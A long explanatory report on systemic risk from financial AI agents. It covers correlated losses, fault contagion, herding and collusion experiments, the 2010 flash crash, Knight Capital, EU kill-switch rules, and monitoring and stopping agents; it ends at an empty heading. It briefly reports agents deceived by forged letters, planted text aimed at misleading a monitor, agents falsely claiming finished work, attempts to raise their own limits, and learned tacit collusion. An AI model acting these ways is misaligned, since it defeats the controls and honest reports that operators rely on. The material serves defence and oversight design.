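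Wagman suggests, among other things, placing each loss on whoever could have prevented it at the lowest cost. The card industry did something similar when it made businesses that hadn't adopted chip cards pay for certain kinds of fraud. But it is harder to establish what caused a bad holiday booking than to check whether a shop has a chip reader. The agent's provider might be responsible for booking the wrong weekend, the airline for losing the bags, and the customer for not saying they wanted a beach. Few customers could afford to prove who was responsible for each problem over a $5,000 trip. It would be more practical for the card issuer or the agent's provider to refund the customer first and then recover the money from whoever was at fault.

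## Controlling many agents that act alike

A company can cap its agent's payments, review the unusual ones and test the agent on thousands of invoices, but none of these controls accounts for what other companies' agents are doing at the same moment. Similarly, an underwriter can price every company's ordinary errors correctly and still go bankrupt if one faulty update hits eight of its customers on the same day.

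Suppose 10,000 companies each keep $1 million of spare cash at the same bank and let an agent decide whether to move it. When news breaks that the bank is in trouble, the agents withdraw all $10 billion within minutes. Each transfer stays within its owner's limits and goes to the owner's own account elsewhere, so a careful reviewer would probably approve it. Together, the transfers could bring down a bank that would otherwise have survived. People can also cause a bank run, as when Silicon Valley Bank's customers tried to withdraw $42 billion on a single day in March 2023, but agents could do it faster and at any hour.

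### Four reasons agents act alike

| Cause | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Common shock | One fault or event hits many agents at once because they share a model, a supplier or data | A model update makes every agent misread account numbers |
| Similar reactions to the same news | Agents decide separately but reach the same decision | Every agent moves cash out of the same bank |
| Herding | Agents copy the trades of others instead of acting on their own information | An agent buys a rising share that its own analysis says is overpriced |
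| Learned collusion | Agents learn by trial and error to compete less | Trading programs all keep their orders small, so that each trade stays profitable |

The causes need different remedies. Hiding agents' trades from one another would reduce herding, for example, but would do nothing about a faulty update.

The causes are hard to distinguish using market data because they all make agents' losses rise and fall together. Nagaraj and Lee suggest changing one thing at a time, such as which agents can exchange messages, and measuring the effect on losses.

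### How far losses average out

Anyone exposed to many agents, such as an insurer, hopes that some will do well when others do badly. How much they can rely on this depends on the correlation ρ between the agents' losses, which is 0 if the losses are unrelated and 1 if they always move together.

Suppose each of n agents has a daily loss with standard deviation σ, a measure of how widely the loss varies around its average. The variance is the square of that, σ². The variance of the total loss adds up n individual variances and a term of ρσ² for each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs of agents:

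variance of the total = nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²

Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average loss per agent:

variance of the average = σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

Adding agents shrinks (1 − ρ)/n towards zero but does not change ρ. With 100 agents and a correlation of 0.3, the variance is 0.307σ², so the standard deviation is 0.55σ, compared with 0.10σ if the agents were independent. The 100 agents provide only as much diversification as about three independent ones.

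| Number of agents | Standard deviation if ρ = 0 | If ρ = 0.1 | If ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00σ | 1.00σ | 1.00σ |
| 10 | 0.32σ | 0.44σ | 0.61σ |
| 100 | 0.10σ | 0.33σ | 0.55σ |
| 10,000 | 0.01σ | 0.32σ | 0.55σ |

Once there are 100 agents, an insurer gains almost nothing by adding more, but it would gain a lot if the correlation between agents fell from 0.3 to 0.1.

Past records are a poor guide to ρ. Suppose 100 companies like the one in the example use the same model, and once in 10,000 days a faulty update misdirects a whole day's payments at all of them. If those days are included, the correlation between two companies' daily losses is about 0.99. But there is a 97.5% chance that a year of 250 working days includes no such day, and an analyst with only that year's records would estimate a correlation near zero.

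### The loss that more agents do not reduce

Nagaraj and Lee apply the same reasoning to the worst days. In their model, each agent's loss consists of its own ordinary loss, which averages 0.15, and a common shock, which has a 3% probability and adds 1 to every agent's loss. These numbers are illustrative, and the unit is the size of the shock.

As the number of agents grows, their ordinary losses average out to 0.15, but the shock still hits all of them. It accounts for three of the worst five periods in every hundred, so the average loss per agent over the worst 5% of periods approaches

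1 × (3% ÷ 5%) + 0.15 = 0.75

The average over all periods is only 0.18. Nagaraj and Lee's simulation with 2,048 agents gave 0.752, very close to the formula's value. Without the shock, the worst-period average would have fallen towards 0.15 as they added agents.

The floor follows from the assumption that one event can hit every agent. That event's likelihood is hard to estimate. Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that a firm may have seen only one such event, or none, so the firm has to assume a probability and check how much the result changes under other assumptions.

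Attackers make the probability even harder to estimate. Someone who finds wording that deceives one company's agent may be able to use it against every company with the same model. Each additional company adds little work but increases the reward. Nagaraj and Lee show that the floor can rise as more agents use the model, because a larger reward attracts more effort from attackers.

### When one agent's fault spreads to others

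Agents can also pass a fault to one another. One agent might write a false account number into a shared supplier list, from which other agents then pay. Nagaraj and Lee describe this with a result from the study of epidemics. If each agent is linked to c others on average, and a fault crosses each link with probability q, the branching ratio is

β = c × q

When β is below 1, the fault dies out. At 0.8, for instance, a fault in one agent reaches about five agents on average, including the first. Above 1, it can reach a large share S of all the agents, where

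S = 1 − e^(−βS)

This calculation puts the share of agents affected at 31% for a branching ratio of 1.2, 64% for 1.6 and 80% for 2. A small increase in the number of links between agents can therefore turn a local problem into one that affects most agents.

A firm can limit the spread of a fault or attack by dividing its agents into groups that share no passwords, tools or records. If each affected agent affects two others on average (a branching ratio of 2) and there are 16 separate groups, a fault that starts in one agent can reach only about 5% of all the agents. The protection is much weaker against an attacker who starts in every group at once.

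The groups must also be unable to message each other. A deceived agent can persuade another to act, and the second agent then uses its own valid permissions without any software failing. In one of Nagaraj and Lee's examples, shared tools and passwords give a branching ratio of 0.8, which looks safe, but messages add 0.4. The total of 1.2 is enough for a fault to reach 31% of the agents.

Adding the two numbers assumes that a persuaded agent can spread the fault by both routes. If it can pass on only the false message, the threshold depends on the larger number, and these agents would stay just below it. The exact threshold also depends on the pattern of links, which Nagaraj and Lee assume is random.

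### Automated selling in the 2010 flash crash

Trading agents affect one another even if their systems aren't connected, because each one's sales lower the price the others see. Suppose every 1% fall in a share's price leads agents to sell enough to push it down another 0.5%. An initial 1% fall then leads to further falls of 0.5%, 0.25% and so on, for a total of 1 ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 2%. If each 1% fall led to another 0.9%, the total would be 10%. This could happen even if each agent sold only 10,000 shares and stayed within every pre-trade limit.

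On 6 May 2010, US share prices fell sharply and recovered within about half an hour. Investors were already nervous about Greece's debts when an investment firm began selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. US regulators found that the firm's program was set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price.

High-frequency traders, whose programs usually hold a position only briefly, bought many of the contracts at first, then began selling, often to one another. This raised the trading volume without bringing in new long-term buyers, and the investment firm's program responded by selling faster. If volume rose from 10,000 to 30,000 contracts a minute, a target of 9% of volume would rise from 900 to 2,700 contracts a minute, even if the extra volume came from the same contracts changing hands repeatedly.

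At its lowest point, the Dow Jones index was almost 1,000 points, or about 9%, below its previous close. The futures price began to recover after the exchange automatically paused trading for five seconds. In the share market, many automated traders had withdrawn because the prices looked wrong, and some shares briefly sold for a cent.

The programs involved followed fixed strategies and were far simpler than today's agents. Aldridge and Krawciw cite research by Kirilenko and colleagues, who found that automated intermediaries did not change their behaviour as prices fell. Each program could therefore work as its designers intended while the market as a whole failed. The causes are still disputed, and US prosecutors later said a British trader's fake orders had contributed.

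Losses can spread between traders that hold similar portfolios. In August 2007, one or more large funds that traded shares by mathematical rules had to sell quickly. The sales moved prices against other funds with similar holdings, although the funds had no formal connection. When Aldridge and Krawciw simulated crowding between two trading agents, the risk that both would suffer large losses at once rose from 39.2% to 79.3%. They used invented data, so these figures illustrate the effect but don't measure it in real markets.

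### Language models that herd less than people

In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) tested whether language models herd by repeating an experiment that Cipriani and Guarino had run with 32 finance professionals in London. Eight traders took turns to buy, sell or do nothing with an asset worth either 0 or 100. Each trader saw the price, the earlier trades and a private signal about the asset's value that was right 70% of the time.

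Hansen and Lee used two versions of Anthropic's Claude and one model each from Meta and Amazon. All eight traders in a market ran on the same model. In one version of the game, the price fully reflected earlier trades, so traders did best by following their own signals. The models did this in 61% of decisions and the professionals in 46%. In the other version, the price adjusted too slowly, so copying others was sometimes profitable. The models never herded in this version and followed their own signals 97% of the time, compared with 51% for the professionals.

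This was not always good judgement, because the models often ignored what the earlier trades revealed. In one case, the price had fallen to 15.52 after a run of sales. A model with a bad signal bought anyway because it had calculated from the signal alone that the asset was worth 30.

Hansen and Lee then told the models when copying would be profitable, to imitate how a trading firm might tune them. In the slow-price version, the models now herded in 47% of decisions, and their average winnings rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the game's currency. A firm that wants its agent to maximise profit could therefore make it herd more without changing the model.

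In another test, Hansen and Lee used red for good news and green for bad. All eight traders running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet got every decision wrong, without copying each other. They bought on bad news and sold on good, even though their instructions stated what each colour meant. The newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet was largely unaffected.

### Trading programs that learn to collude

Programs that learn from their own profits can come to behave like a cartel. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulates a market in which a few trading programs know what an asset is worth and other investors do not. If the programs buy heavily, the price jumps towards the true value and their profit disappears. They would earn more as a group by trading less, but each could gain by trading more than the others.

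The programs used Q-learning, a method that estimates how much each action earns and gradually favours the best one. They could not communicate, and each optimised only for its own profit. Dou and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each setting, and the programs took between 20 million and 50 billion trading periods to settle on a strategy. Their average profits then exceeded the competitive level at every amount of random trading tested.

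The programs reached this outcome in two ways. When there was little random trading and many investors ignored the asset's true value, the programs learned to punish deviation. If the price moved unexpectedly far, they all traded aggressively for a while, which cut everyone's profits and made deviating unattractive.

In noisier markets, bad luck deterred aggressive trading just as a threat would. A program that lost money by chance while trading aggressively stopped doing so, and never learned that aggressive trading was profitable on average. All the programs ended up trading too cautiously, which Dou and colleagues call "artificial stupidity". Running identical algorithms made both outcomes easier to reach but was not necessary for either.

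Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to calling the trading programs' behavior collusion, since the Wharton paper says there was no agreement, communication or intent. Other investors get a worse market either way, but the distinction affects the remedy because competition authorities usually look for agreements, and there are none here. The remedy also depends on whether the programs are punishing each other or are just cautious, because a rule that prevents punishment would not make a cautious program compete.

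In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) devised a test to distinguish agents that punish a rival for deviating from agents that are simply timid. They copy a running market, make one agent deviate for a single period in the copy, and compare how its rivals behave in the two versions. Q-learning traders had moved 86% of the way from competition to a cartel, yet the rivals did not react to the deviation, and it was profitable. These traders were timid, as Dou and colleagues had found in similar markets. In a separate game where firms set prices, Q-learning programs did punish deviation, responding to a price cut with a cut 1.3 times as large.

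Tran and Yu also trained small language models in the pricing game, and the results depended on the training opponent. A model trained against copies of itself learned to charge a fixed mark-up regardless of what its rivals did. When trained against a rival that kept undercutting it, a model learned to match price cuts. In four of nine training runs, this matching made a 10% price cut unprofitable for a rival, so two such models could sustain cartel prices. Tran and Yu also instructed nine untrained models to set prices, and only one punished price cuts.

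### Different models that make the same mistakes

A bank that uses one model to check another relies on them to make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption on more than 350 models. In one dataset, covering 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random guessing would have produced a match a third of the time. In a larger set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

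Models from the same developer or with similar designs made more similar errors. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different developers. A firm that picks the two best models available may therefore get less variety than it expects.

In a hiring test, Kim and colleagues had 20 simulated employers each pick a language model at random and interview their top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the employers' choices had been unrelated, the figure would have been about 0.3%. Lenders could cause a similar problem if their agents all rejected the same borrowers.

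Having several models vote does not necessarily improve accuracy. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%.

None of these percentages can be used as ρ in the diversification formula. They describe which wrong answer two models choose when both fail, and exam questions often include one especially tempting wrong answer. The correlation between agents' payment losses could be higher or lower.

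### Why the experiments do not contradict each other

The finding that language models rarely follow the crowd is consistent with findings that models make the same mistakes and that programs learn to act as a cartel, because the experiments measured different things. Hansen and Lee gave each trader its own signal, so traders who followed their signals often disagreed. In a real market, many agents read the same news and company accounts, so agents that each follow their own analysis, as the models did in the experiment, may all sell at once.

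Unlike the language models, the trading programs in Dou and colleagues' study had also gone through millions of rounds of practice in which profit shaped their behaviour. A firm that uses an off-the-shelf model is closer to Hansen and Lee's experiment, but it moves closer to the collusion studies if it keeps training its agent on trading profits.

An agent can therefore be less likely than a person to copy others, but more likely to make the same mistake as another agent. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) notes that a market can work efficiently even if each trader is naive, as long as their errors are independent. If the agents all make the same error, their trades no longer cancel out.

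### Who can apply each control

| Control | What one firm can do | What needs an exchange, a supplier or an authority | How it can make agents more alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied models and suppliers | Use more than one model | Measure how many firms depend on each supplier | Every firm chooses the same top two models |
| Staggered timing | Update its agents in stages and vary when they trade | Release updates to customers in stages | Every firm waits the same length of time |
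| Limits on combined positions | Cap the total across its own agents | Monitor and limit positions across firms | Every firm sells when it reaches the same limit |
| Joint stress tests | Test its own agents together | Add up firms' responses and their effect on prices | Every firm prepares for the same scenario |
| Market-wide trading halts | None | Set and enforce them | Agents rush to sell before the halt |

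Firms have too little reason to pay for these controls. Suppose a second model would cost the example company $100,000 a year, save it $60,000 in expected losses, and save other firms $200,000 by making a failure across firms less likely. The company would lose $40,000 by buying it, although the firms together would gain $160,000. Nagaraj and Lee find that this underinvestment grows with the amount of harm a firm can pass on, and treat it as the main argument for regulation.

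### Varied models and suppliers

The example company could split its payments evenly between two agents running on different models. Suppose each model has a fault once in 10,000 days that misdirects everything its agent pays. The company's loss on such a day would fall from $1.9 million to $950,000, but such days would come twice as often, so the average loss would not change. Losing the full $1.9 million in one day would become extremely unlikely if the faults were independent, which is probably true of a faulty update from one supplier but not of a forged letter that deceives both models.

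A firm that buys from two suppliers may still get the same model from both, because many software companies build on another company's model. Kim and colleagues found two models, one from Google and one from the company Writer, that gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, and knew of no publicly stated connection between them. A firm should therefore ask each supplier which model and cloud provider it depends on, and require notice if either changes.

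Gong argues that the danger from agents depends less on how intelligent they are than on how varied they are, how closely their decisions are tied to execution, and how much infrastructure they share. Only an authority can measure dependence across the whole financial system. Since January 2025, EU law has required financial firms to keep registers of their technology suppliers, which gives supervisors some of the data they need. One common measure of concentration is the sum of the squared market shares. If three models serve 60%, 30% and 10% of firms, the sum is 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.46. Dividing 1 by 0.46 gives about 2.2, so the market is about as varied as one with two equal suppliers.

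Running agents on different models may not stop them from incurring losses together if they respond to each other. Nagaraj and Lee model agents that share no technology but give more weight to other agents' behaviour in bad times, and the agents' losses then rise together. With illustrative numbers, the average loss was 0.292 over the worst 5% of periods, against 0.173 overall. No experiment has yet tested whether agents follow others more under stress, but Nagaraj and Lee propose doing so by repeating the herding experiment with less time or conflicting signals.

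### Staggered timing

A firm with many agents can update a tenth of them first and wait a few days before updating the rest. If the update is faulty, most of the agents are still running the old version. Halving the share of agents exposed to a common shock lowers the worst-period loss from 0.304 to 0.157 in another of Nagaraj and Lee's illustrative calculations, this one for irreversible harm. A supplier can protect far more firms by releasing updates to its customers in stages.

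Staggering trades is harder. Suppose 100 agents each have 10,000 shares to sell, and buyers can absorb 50,000 shares a minute without a large fall in the price. If all the agents sell at once, they offer 20 times what buyers can absorb in a minute. Spreading the sales over 20 minutes would avoid a large fall, but each agent does better by selling first. A firm can vary the timing of its own agents' trades, but it has little reason to wait while its competitors sell. An exchange could impose random delays on everyone, although these would also hold up sellers who need cash to meet a margin call.

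### Combined limits and joint stress tests

If a firm lets each of ten agents hold $1 million of the same share, it may end up holding $10 million of it. To keep the total below $4 million, the firm must make all ten use one policy check that reserves part of the limit before each order, as the example company's check does for payments.

No firm can see its competitors' positions. A clearing house, which guarantees trades between its members, sees more and can demand extra margin from members with large positions. Even so, a cap on everyone's combined holdings would be difficult to enforce. A regulator could hardly forbid one firm to buy a share because 99 others using the same model already own it. Raising margin demands whenever prices fall can also backfire, because many agents will sell at the same time to raise the cash.

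Joint stress tests can reveal crowded positions without limiting them in advance. A firm that tests its agents alone usually assumes that its own sales will not move the price much. An authority that tests many firms together can include the effect of their combined sales. Suppose 20 firms each report that their agents would sell $50 million if a share index fell 5%. If those sales, $1 billion in total, would push the index down another 3%, the authority runs the test again with a fall of 8%. It repeats this until the agents stop selling or the market has plainly failed.

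The authority can also compare the firms' results with its own estimate, based on indicators such as how many agents share a model. In a simulation by Nagaraj and Lee, such indicators explained 95% of the variation in risk when they covered every cause, but only 53% when the agents had a hidden factor in common. A large gap between the firms' results and the estimate would give the authority reason to look for a connection it had missed, such as a shared data supplier.

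To test for collusion, an exchange could adapt Tran and Yu's method by asking firms to run copies of their agents in a simulated market and making one agent act differently from the rest. Authorities should vary the scenarios from year to year, because firms that all prepare for one published scenario may end up with similar portfolios.

### Market-wide trading halts

A trading halt interrupts the feedback between falling prices and automated sales. In the United States, trading in all shares stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below its previous close, and again at 13%, unless it is late in the afternoon. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day. Trading halted under these rules on four days in March 2020. During the flash crash, the first threshold was 10%, and the market did not quite reach it. Regulators later lowered the threshold and added price bands for individual shares, with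 a five-minute pause if a share stays at the edge of its band.

A halt gives people time to discover that a price is wrong or that an agent has misread the news. It helps less when the bad news is true. Hansen and Lee similarly suggest that halts can curb unfounded herding, but that investors fleeing an insolvent bank will keep selling until somebody restores its solvency.

A halt can also cause the selling it is meant to prevent. In January 2016, China began halting trading for 15 minutes when its main share index fell 5%, and for the rest of the day when it fell 7%. Investors rushed to sell before a halt could stop them. On 7 January, trading ended for the day less than half an hour after it opened, and regulators suspended the system that night. AI agents that know the threshold could sell even faster.

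Agents take many actions that these halts cannot stop. Cryptocurrencies trade around the clock on platforms in many countries, and no single authority can stop them all. The operator of an instant payment system could suspend it, but that would also delay wages and margin payments.

Firms create a similar danger when they all set their agents to stop under the same conditions. Suppose 100 trading firms each use a kill switch that halts buying and selling once prices fall 5%. Each firm is protecting itself sensibly, but they all stop buying at once, just when sellers need buyers. Similarly, if 100 companies like the one in the example stopped their supplier-payment agents after the same warning about a model, they would hold back $200 million a day.

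Different thresholds help only partly, because the first firms to stop may push prices down far enough to reach the next firms' thresholds. Trading firms could instead reduce the size of their agents' orders gradually as prices fall. Companies that pay suppliers could keep an older rule-based system ready to pay verified accounts while the agents are off.

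## Monitoring, stopping and restarting an agent

A kill switch is useful only if somebody knows that something has gone wrong. Monitoring can prevent further faulty payments, though it can't reverse one that has settled. The company therefore needs to know what normal activity looks like, which departures from it justify stopping the agent, and who will respond and how.

### What to count

The agent proposes a payment, the policy check or a reviewer may refuse it, the signing service submits it to the bank, and the bank settles it. A fault can show up at any of these points. On a normal day with 410 invoices due, the example company might see these figures:

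| Measure | Count | Compared with | Share | What a rise or fall might mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed | 420 | 410 invoices due | 102% | A rise: the agent is repeating requests |
| Refused | 18 | 420 proposed | 4.3% | A rise: someone has deceived the agent, or a limit is too tight |
| Submitted | 402 | 402 approved | 100% | A rise: payments are bypassing the policy check |
| Settled | 400 | 402 submitted | 99.5% | A fall: the bank is rejecting account numbers |
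| Found to be wrong | One a week | 2,000 settled a week | 0.05% | A rise: the agent or its records have got worse |

Monitoring should show each count alongside the total it comes from. For example, 18 refusals are normal on a day when the agent proposes 420 payments, but 18 out of 210 is double the usual refusal rate.

DX Research Group's *Response to Consultation*, sent to the Financial Stability Board in 2026, argues for this kind of reporting. The firm develops trading agents and has a commercial interest, because it offered its own product, DX Terminal Pro, as a case study. For 21 days from February 2026, the product ran 3,505 customer accounts, each with its own agent trading 12 assets on a blockchain. The agents' models ran about 7.5 million times and produced 300,000 blockchain actions, or one for every 25 runs.

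DX Research Group reports a 99.9% settlement rate for transactions that passed its checks and went to the blockchain. This figure doesn't show whether the trades made money or matched what customers wanted, and the firm warns against treating reliable settlement as proof of profit or safety.

Within one hour, 1,544 of the firm's 3,454 active accounts bought the same asset, although the agents could not message each other. Monitoring each agent separately would have missed this worrying result, because each purchase might have looked ordinary by itself. A firm with many agents therefore also needs to track their combined purchases.

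### Checking the agent's records against the bank's

To investigate a bad payment, staff need a log of the agent's instructions, the documents it read, the model version, the payment it proposed, the policy check's decision, the exact instruction sent and the bank's reply. The Financial Stability Board's June draft also suggested recording which tools and databases an agent uses, since an agent that opens customer files it doesn't need may be exceeding its task. The agent must not be able to edit the log, and the company should restrict who can read it because it will contain bank details.

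Reconciliation means comparing the agent's record of its actions with the records of the bank, exchange or blockchain. The company should use the signing service's log for this instead of the agent's own report, because agents sometimes claim to have finished work they haven't done. Three kinds of mismatch matter:

- The bank shows a payment that the company has no record of sending, so someone may be using the company's credentials.
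- The company's log shows a payment that the bank never made, so a supplier is still waiting.
- Both show the payment, but the amounts or account numbers differ, so something changed the instruction on the way.

Reconciliation can run every minute if the bank reports instant payments as they settle. But it won't catch a payment to a criminal if the payer's records and the bank's both contain the criminal's account number. A statement from the real supplier would reveal the problem by showing the invoice as unpaid, but it may arrive weeks later.

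### Signs that call for a halt

Events that justify stopping the agent at once include a bank payment with no matching record, an attempt by the agent to change its own limits, a failure of the log or the monitoring software, and a call from a supplier who says they never asked to change banks.

Other signs are matters of degree, such as the number of payments the policy check refuses. The example company's agent proposes about 52 payments an hour, and the check normally refuses about two of them. If refusals occur independently, a rule that halts the agent after eight refusals in an hour would cause a false alarm roughly once a quarter. A threshold of ten would cause one only once every several years, but would take longer to detect a real attack. The Financial Stability Board's draft favoured setting performance thresholds in advance where possible, rather than after seeing the results.

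Weak evidence is enough to justify stopping the company's agent. Delaying 400 payments by a day would cost at most about $1,000 in late fees, at $2.50 each, whereas an hour of misdirected payments would cost $237,500. If an attack would otherwise run for another hour, stopping is worthwhile when the chance that the alarm is genuine exceeds 1,000 ÷ 237,500, or about 0.4%.

### What fifteen minutes cost

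Suppose a fault begins at 10:00. Staff take ten minutes to notice it and five more to stop the agent. At 50 payments an hour, the money sent in that time is

50 × 15/60 × $5,000 = $62,500

The company recovers 5% of the money sent and loses the rest, about $59,000. Noticing the fault five minutes sooner would reduce the amount sent by about $21,000. If the only person allowed to stop the agent were at lunch for an hour, the amount sent would rise to $312,500.

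The $20,000 daily cap on new and changed accounts would stop many frauds sooner than this. The $62,500 applies to faults that the cap doesn't catch, such as when a criminal has persuaded staff to mark false accounts as verified.

Firms can measure these delays in drills. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an insurer with a commercial interest in such data, suggested in its response to the Board that firms track how long they take to detect, contain, reverse or reconcile wrong actions.

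### Stopping the agent, step by step

At the example company, a stop could go as follows:

1. Staff set the policy check to refuse every new request. This takes effect immediately and doesn't depend on the agent obeying an instruction to stop.
2. They revoke the agent's passwords, access tokens (digital passes that let software in without a new login) and open sessions, including any that it has shared with other agents.
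3. They cancel everything that hasn't left the company, such as held payments and transfers scheduled for tomorrow. A trading firm also cancels its open orders on exchanges.
4. They ask the bank about every payment that it hasn't confirmed, and request the return of any wrong payment that has settled.
5. They take over whatever the agent has left unfinished, such as urgent invoices or, at a trading firm, shares it has bought.

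Deactivating an agent should include revoking its credentials. Stephen T, who responded to the Board's consultation as an individual, writes that "deactivating the agent while its tokens remain live is not deactivation". He recommends setting a target time from the decision to full deactivation and testing it in regular exercises. At a trading firm, however, the agent's credential may be the only one that can cancel its orders. Revoking it would then leave those orders on the exchange, where they may still trade. The firm should therefore give staff a separate credential that can cancel orders but not place them.

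When an agent is stopped, the bank may not have confirmed some payments the company has already sent. Staff should handle these like any payment whose reply from the bank was lost, or they could make the same payment twice.

### Why switching off a trading agent can leave a firm exposed

Suppose an agent buys 100,000 shares at $50 and plans to protect the $5 million position by selling share-index futures, contracts that gain value for the seller when the market falls. If a kill switch works correctly but stops the agent between the two trades, the firm holds the shares without the protection, and a 4% fall in their price costs it $200,000.

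Cancelling every open order can also remove protection against losses. If the firm had an order to sell the shares once the price fell to $48, and the kill switch cancelled it, a drop to $44 would cost the firm up to $400,000 more. Selling everything immediately is also risky, because a large sale pushes the price down.

A trading firm should decide in advance which protective orders to keep when it stops an agent and which trader will take over the positions. That trader needs access that doesn't go through the agent. DX Research Group gave its customers separate controls to pause an agent, withdraw uninvested money and sell everything in an emergency, so a customer could stop new trades without selling.

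### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital had no such plan in 2012. The following account comes from the SEC's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

Knight ran a program called SMARS that split customers' share orders into smaller ones and sent them to trading venues. In July 2012, the firm updated SMARS for a new service at the New York Stock Exchange. Knight meant the update to replace the code for Power Peg, an old function it had stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. The update also reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on.

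Power Peg had become dangerous while nobody was using it. It originally counted the shares it bought or sold so that it would stop once a customer's order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved that counting function to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg.

Knight installed the update in stages from 27 July, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and no written procedure required a check. From about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30.

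Seven servers then handled the new orders correctly. The eighth started Power Peg, which kept sending orders because its mechanism for stopping no longer worked. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, almost 19,000 trades per order. Knight had no control that compared the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it.

Senior staff saw a large position building when the market opened. Their monitoring screen did not show the firm's limits, sent no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. The account they were watching also collected trades from several sources, so they could not quickly tell where the shares were coming from.

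Knight had no procedure for responding to an incident like this, so its technology team tried to repair the system while it was still trading. In one attempt, the team removed the new code from the seven servers that were working. This made things much worse, because the old code left on those servers responded to the reused setting and started Power Peg there as well.

Knight eventually lost more than $460 million, or over $10 million for each minute of the fault. The loss came from billions of dollars of unwanted positions that Knight still held when the orders stopped. Its trades also moved prices for everyone else. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight's trades made up more than half the volume.

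The SEC found that Knight had broken the market access rule because it lacked adequate checks on orders leaving SMARS, automatic limits for the whole firm, and clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. The SEC also criticised Knight's response to an error in October 2011, when the firm lost nearly $7.5 million after using test data in live trading. Knight fixed that problem but did not check whether other systems could send bad orders. It agreed to pay $12 million without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC (2013) described the case as its first enforcement action under the rule.

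Knight's staff could have stopped the losses by disconnecting SMARS, and worked out Power Peg's role afterwards.

### The EU's kill-switch rule

EU law requires investment firms that use trading algorithms to be able to stop them. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* requires a firm to be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders at any or all trading venues it uses. The firm must also know which algorithm, trader or client is responsible for each order, because otherwise it could not cancel only one algorithm's orders.

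*Kill functionality* (2017), guidance from the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), allows a firm to use a combination of switches and procedures instead of a single button, provided that one decision by the firm can immediately withdraw all its orders or any subset of them.

Other parts of the regulation cover much of what went wrong at Knight:

| Requirement | Related weakness at Knight |
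|---|---|
| Alerts within five seconds of an event | No automatic alerts about the firm's exposure |
| Monitoring by the trader and by an independent risk function | Staff watching a screen that did not show the limits |
| Automatic shutdown after a set number of repeated executions, until a designated person restarts the system | A program that repeated orders without end |
| Reconciliation with trading venues' records, in real time where venues supply them in real time | Completed orders that SMARS did not register |
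| A plan for shutting down without disrupting the market and for managing open positions, tested every year | No incident procedure |

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) also requires trading venues to be able to cancel a member's orders when the member asks and is technically unable to cancel them itself.

These rules apply to AI trading agents too, at least when an investment firm uses them on a regulated venue. In February, ESMA (2026) published a briefing to help national supervisors apply the rules consistently. According to the law firm CMS's summary, *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, algorithmic trading includes any order for which a computer determines even one detail beyond routine routing. A firm that rents an algorithm must be able to suspend it without the supplier's consent. The briefing isn't binding,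 but it indicates what supervisors will expect.

The kill-switch rule covers only orders that haven't yet traded, so a firm that has already bought $3 billion of shares still owns them after using the switch. The rule doesn't apply to an agent that pays suppliers, but the example company could adopt most of its requirements.

### Using AI to monitor agents

Software can produce an alert within five seconds, but a person then has to work out what it means. Nobody could read every step an agent takes as it happens. The Asian Banker reported that the Financial Stability Board's draft expected firms to use AI monitors as their agents multiplied, with people responding to the alerts. IOSCO, the international organisation of securities regulators, says some regulators are experimenting with AI that assesses other AI systems.

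False alarms limit how much authority such a monitor can have. Suppose a monitor at the example company flags 90% of wrong payments but also 1% of correct ones. It raises about four false alarms a day and catches a wrong payment about once every five or six days, so only about one alarm in 23 is real. If every alarm stopped the agent for 15 minutes, the agent would be off for about an hour a day.

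The company can match its response to the number of flags. One flag could hold only the flagged payment, while three within ten minutes could stop the agent. If false alarms are independent, they would stop the agent about three times a year. If an attack redirected every payment, the monitor would normally raise three flags in about four minutes. With an automatic stop, about $17,000 would leave the company instead of $62,500.

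Those figures hold only if the monitor recognises the attack. A monitor that reads the same forged letter as the agent may also fail to detect the forgery. An attacker can also plant text to mislead the monitor, such as a sentence claiming that the finance director has already checked the account.

Using a different model for the monitor helps somewhat, but giving it different information probably helps more. The Financial Stability Board's draft similarly describes comparisons in testing as most useful when the second system uses other data or methods. The company's monitor could check bank records, verified supplier details and payment history without reading the invoice or the agent's explanation. The forged letter then couldn't mislead it, although it might raise more false alarms about genuine changes.

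Simple rules should still handle whatever they can, such as comparing payments sent with payments approved. AI monitors are more useful for patterns that are hard to write as rules, such as an agent gradually searching more of the mailbox than its task requires.

A monitor should be able to stop the agent but not restart it or raise its limits. An attacker who deceives the monitor can then cause a delay but can't release money. The attacker might still trigger false alarms, perhaps to rush staff into paying by hand, so manual payments need the same policy check as the agent's.

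### Restarting in stages

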